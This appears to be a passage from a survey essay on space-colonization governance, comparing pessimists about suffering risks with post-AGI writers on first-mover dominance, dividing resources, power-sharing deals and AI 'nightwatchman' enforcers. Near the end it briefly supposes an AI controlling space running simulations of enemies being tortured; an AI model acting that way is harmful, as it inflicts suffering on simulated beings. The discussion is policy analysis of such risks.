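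The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Torres lumps together very different kinds of settlement. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would produce the effects Torres fears. The comparison with empires seems generous, since Forethought estimates that historical empires coped with delays of up to about three months. But he is surely right that a Martian colony and a colony in another galaxy need separate arguments.

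Ćirković also dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapons in Torres's paper. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least the energy contained in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and the destruction would last tens of millions of years. He adds that warlike instincts come from natural selection and that our distant descendants may lose them. However, the security dilemma can arise from mistrust alone, so peaceful instincts might not be enough to prevent it.

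The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) inspired Torres's argument, is more concerned with the solar system. He fears that colonies there would fight one another or Earth, possibly with redirected asteroids, and that a world government facing hostile colonies would become tyrannical. He would expand space science and the monitoring of arms agreements, but postpone settlement for at least several centuries.

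Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that humanity has to solve the underlying problem, anarchy between states, whether or not it leaves Earth. He proposes a federation in which each colony governs itself but belongs from the start to a larger body that guarantees its citizens' rights. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original thirteen without any of them becoming totalitarian. Distance need not prevent such a federation, since a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, while a signal from Earth reaches Mars in at most about twenty minutes and Pluto in about five hours.

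This answers Deudney fairly well on distance, but the American example is troubling for anyone worried about s-risks. The federal constitution left slavery in place, and several new states joined as slave states. For decades the federation protected its citizens' liberties while millions of people it did not count as citizens had none. Animals and artificial minds could easily end up in the same position. Crawford's plan also depends on a world government, which he admits would face formidable political obstacles, and his argument about delays applies only within the solar system.

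Marko Kovic shares much of the pessimists' alarm but concludes that we have a duty to start building governance for space colonization. He argues in *Risks of space colonization* (2021) that we have this duty because the harm could far exceed all the good in humanity's future. In an earlier version, he called a worldwide ban unrealistic because governments and companies were already working towards settlement. He isn't sure that governance will come in time, given how little progress there has been in recent decades.

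Caleb Peppiatt, a former research intern at Baumann's Center, makes the most explicit argument for waiting in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). Peppiatt argues that we should not do something now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe that nobody can yet reliably prevent, and could be postponed without losing comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks this rules out seeding other planets with microbes or founding independent colonies that can expand further, at least until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering. It does not rule out settlement within the solar system, which may be easier to govern.

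The claim that little would be lost by waiting is the most open to dispute. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would waste only a tiny fraction of their resources. But a catastrophe on Earth could end the chance to leave, and Crawford warns that people who wait for centuries may miss their opportunity. Even if waiting is best for humanity as a whole, a company or state may see an advantage in going first.

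Restraint would therefore need governance too, because somebody would have to stop the launches. That should be much easier than policing distant colonies, since everyone who might launch a ship to another star is still in the solar system. But Ćirković warns that Torres's reasoning would also justify rigid and repressive control of humanity on Earth, and a body able to stop every launch would be well placed to impose such control.

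In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) suggests a bargain instead. He thinks colonisation is more likely to increase suffering than to reduce it, but because many people care a great deal about humanity's spread into space, he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. Unlike a moratorium, this would give enthusiasts a reason to help develop the safeguards. People who want to reduce suffering have little to offer in return beyond their consent, which will be worth much less once colonisation is under way.

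## How post-AGI space governance differs

Baumann thought large-scale settlement might begin within the next few centuries. Writers on post-AGI space governance instead start from the arrival of AGI and expect the important decisions within decades, or perhaps only a few years after it.

Their reasoning begins with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and builds better AI, which speeds up the research further. According to Forethought's list of its papers, *Our research*, this could produce a century's worth of new technology in a few years. Robots could then mine asteroids to build solar panels and more robots, so industry in space could grow without waiting for launches from Earth. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum guesses that construction of a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar panels orbiting the Sun, could start between 2035 and 2060.

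In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that governments and companies don't seriously discuss how to govern such an expansion. He presumes they think it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. By the time they change their minds, it may be only a few years away.

The shift towards AGI had begun by 2022, when Carson Ezell wrote on the forum that "some aspects" of the space governance framework would probably remain after AGI. Ezell favoured mechanisms that could scale to coordinate space powers after AGI, and suggested using space to test forms of governance that might later work for AI. By 2024 the new approach had a name, and Jonas Vollmer (2024) gave a talk called *Post AGI Space Governance* at a workshop run by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit.

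### Outgrowing everyone else

MacAskill gives two reasons to care about space governance. One is that a country or company might use space to turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. His account is brief, but with some details from the forum post on Dyson swarms it runs as follows:

1. One country or company gains a temporary lead in AI and robotics.
2. It sends machines to collect asteroid material and sunlight that nobody owns. American law already lets companies keep what they mine.
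3. The machines build more machines, so the operation grows exponentially.
4. The leader gains access to vastly more of the Sun's energy than its rivals have.
5. The leader's economy outgrows all the others, and it can dominate them without a war.

A small head start matters because of the third step. If the machines double in number every month, a leader with a year's start has 4,096 times as many as a rival just starting. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same, and the leader may have claimed the best asteroids before the rival has built much. The forum contributor assumes slower growth, with the leader's solar panels covering about eighty times their original area after four years. A rival starting then would need to invest $40 billion to match the leader's initial $500 million.

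Readers of that post raised good objections. One pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that nobody could hide a research effort larger than the Apollo programme. Another doubted that a one-year gap would open, because every power with the technology would start growing as fast as it could. A third guessed that explosive growth on Earth would decide the contest before anyone needed space. Forethought had examined that possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which argues that an actor with more than half of all resources could keep increasing its share if it didn't trade.

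Forethought's later work suggests that a permanent victory through space is possible but unlikely. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider whether a first mover could shut others out, either by occupying scarce orbits and lunar sites or by shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. According to Forethought's summary, they put the chance of a big but recoverable lead from growth in space at about 85%, and the chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, at about 5%. These numbers are only judgements, but even a 5% chance of one actor controlling everything would justify some modest precautions.

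The United States is the most likely first mover. According to the notes to a November 2026 Forethought podcast, SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock rivals out but refrain from using them. Rivals could also fight back by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites.

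### Who gets the stars

MacAskill's other reason is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time. He thinks that by default, whoever grabs the resources first will hold them indefinitely ("seizers keepers"), and that this could waste almost all of their potential value.

He doesn't know what should replace it. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out future generations and perhaps digital people. Some resources might belong to individuals and others to humanity collectively, but then someone has to choose the decision process. He also asks whether owners may create beings that "suffer egregiously", the question that most concerned Baumann.

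Because these questions are so hard, MacAskill would first try to postpone having to answer them. Governments could ban the ownership of certain space resources, or require international approval before anyone claims them. These rules could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws to forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today. Baumann similarly hopes to find rules that no side in existing disputes opposes.

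They disagree more about how long rules should last. Baumann hoped that good early rules would last, whereas MacAskill wants many early rules to expire. AGI might make it possible to enforce a law forever, so a mistake could become permanent. He therefore recommends that major new laws expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless they are renewed. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

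The precedent gives some hope that countries would sign a restriction, but less hope about what happens afterwards. If the restriction was due to expire just as one country gained a large lead, that country would have a strong reason to let it lapse. MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay the grab for space resources, so he also wants people to work out better ways of sharing them.

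### A worked example: sharing before the race

Some fair agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win, so delay could mean losing the chance to make them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such agreements to house insurance, which an owner must buy before lightning strikes.

Suppose powers A and B each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. Both are risk-averse and value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

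- If they race, each expects a value of ½ × log(10,000) + ½ × log(1) = 2. A guaranteed 100 units would be worth the same.
- If they agree to take 5,000 units each, both are sure of log(5,000), or about 3.7.

Both should therefore prefer to share. But once A has won, keeping everything is worth 4 to A, and sharing is still worth only 3.7, so A refuses. B has nothing to offer that would change A's mind.

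The opportunity for agreement usually shrinks before it disappears. With these numbers, A would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. At 99%, it would demand at least 91% of the resources. The odds could also move back towards even, but Forethought shows that the possible loss from waiting outweighs the possible gain. So on average, the two sides gain most by agreeing as early as possible.

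The result depends heavily on risk aversion. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the race would offer an average of 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the guaranteed 5,000, and neither power would want the deal. Most governments would probably prefer the guaranteed share, but a regime that wanted to spread its ideology through as much of the universe as possible might prefer to race.

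Even a willing signatory might cheat later. If A discovers that it can win by breaking the deal, it is in much the same position as the victor in the example. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations, somewhat as the superpowers did under nuclear arms treaties. They might also build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, since one side might develop the decisive technology in secret, but it is more hopeful than not.

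### The case for waiting

The main objection is that people might make enormous, irreversible decisions before they understand them. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Ordinary people might sell claims to distant stars just as cheaply. Another forum writer adds that lawyers can easily set out duties for outcomes they can list in advance, but AGI may bring outcomes that nobody has imagined.

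Forethought proposes some safeguards, such as limiting people to staking perhaps 10% of their future resources, and cancelling deals that a later AI judges to have been ill-conceived. In a reply to finm's forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Forethought researcher, suggests that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them later. He suspects that truly wise deals would look quite different from the ones in the paper.

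Other readers doubted that dividing space between two powers was a good aim. One feared war, threats and a wasteful race for resources between them, and preferred a single superintelligence over which both countries had some influence. Another thought that if the United States and China could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe.

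Forethought mentions the option of limiting early deals to ownership, which would leave uses to be agreed later. For anyone worried about s-risks, that would be dangerous, because it could produce the arrangement Baumann most wanted to avoid, in which each power does as it pleases in its own territory. Forethought also suggests restricting how owners may use their resources, to prevent what others see as major wrongs. A power-sharing deal would need some such restriction from the start, because each power might later refuse limits on territory it already held.

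### Three stages, and one bad colony

A forum post on Dyson swarms describes three successive contests for control of the long-term future. Somebody might win control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might win the solar system by dominating the Sun's energy. If nobody wins that contest either, the competition moves to the galaxy. The writer guesses that the contest on Earth is about 70% of what determines the long-term future and the solar system contest about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the galaxy.

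The galaxy matters so little because the Sun is the best place to launch ships from. Suppose one power sends a ship straight to Alpha Centauri, while another stays and builds a Dyson swarm. The ship might take about a century to arrive. In that time, the builder could use the swarm's energy to send faster ships and to block the lasers that the first ship might need to speed up or slow down. If this is right, negotiators should worry about asteroid mining and solar power before territory around other stars.

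The contributor would still regard unchecked competition for the galaxy as a moral catastrophe and, like Forethought, expects a few of the many colonies to do terrible things, such as using a whole Dyson swarm to run digital minds in torment. The contributor also guesses that a star system could hold off an attacker with about five times its energy. That would prevent many wars but also make Baumann's unreachable tyrants more likely.

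A single colony might even ruin the whole galaxy. Some physicists think empty space may be only temporarily stable, so an extreme experiment could start a bubble of altered physics that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if people settled 100 billion star systems, each century would bring 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk. The danger may not be real, and in a later post the contributor put the chance that such threats exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Advanced civilisations might also converge on similar values, so that few would try anything so reckless. If they converged on compassion, that would be reassuring about s-risks too.

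Measures against destruction don't necessarily prevent suffering. The contributor considers limiting how many stars each civilisation may control, so that none could destroy the galaxy. But one star could probably power enough suffering minds for an s-risk. Forethought would put an enforcing AI, the nightwatchman, on every ship, and suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others, but Forethought acknowledges that this separation would not prevent suffering risks. To protect a galaxy's inhabitants, a nightwatchman would have to stay on for as long as anyone lived there.

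### The approaches side by side

| | Baumann's 2020 essay | Post-AGI work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Large-scale settlement, perhaps within a few centuries, with AI as a possible cause | AGI and self-replicating machines, perhaps within years or decades |
| Main harm feared | War, lawlessness and cruelty across many star systems | Permanent dominance by one country or company, and later the acts of rogue colonies |
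| Reason to act early | Distance may make later agreements unenforceable | A leader may seize the resources or lose its reason to share |
| Place that matters first | Other star systems | Earth and the solar system |
| Role of AI | A possible trigger that might also override early rules | The trigger, the source of the leader's power, and a possible enforcer |
| Measures | Research, fair agreements, and limits on what owners may do | Temporary restrictions, conditional rules, power-sharing deals and AI enforcers |

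The two approaches overlap more than they appear to in the table. Baumann had already noted that AI could trigger space settlement, though mainly as an objection to answer, and his fear of a race for resources is close to MacAskill's first worry. If AGI brings settlement forward, Baumann's case for drafting rules now becomes stronger, because much of the delay that weakened it is gone. But the objection that AI will make those rules irrelevant also becomes stronger.

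The newer writers take suffering seriously, although most worry more about who will hold power. Forethought's nightwatchman paper lists astronomical suffering among the three great harms a rogue star system could cause. MacAskill warns that an AI in control of space might run simulations of its enemies being tortured. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital, and recommends early work on their rights. He thinks AI companies will train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If so, there might be nobody to represent digital beings in a bargain between the United States and China, even though they have the most to lose from it.
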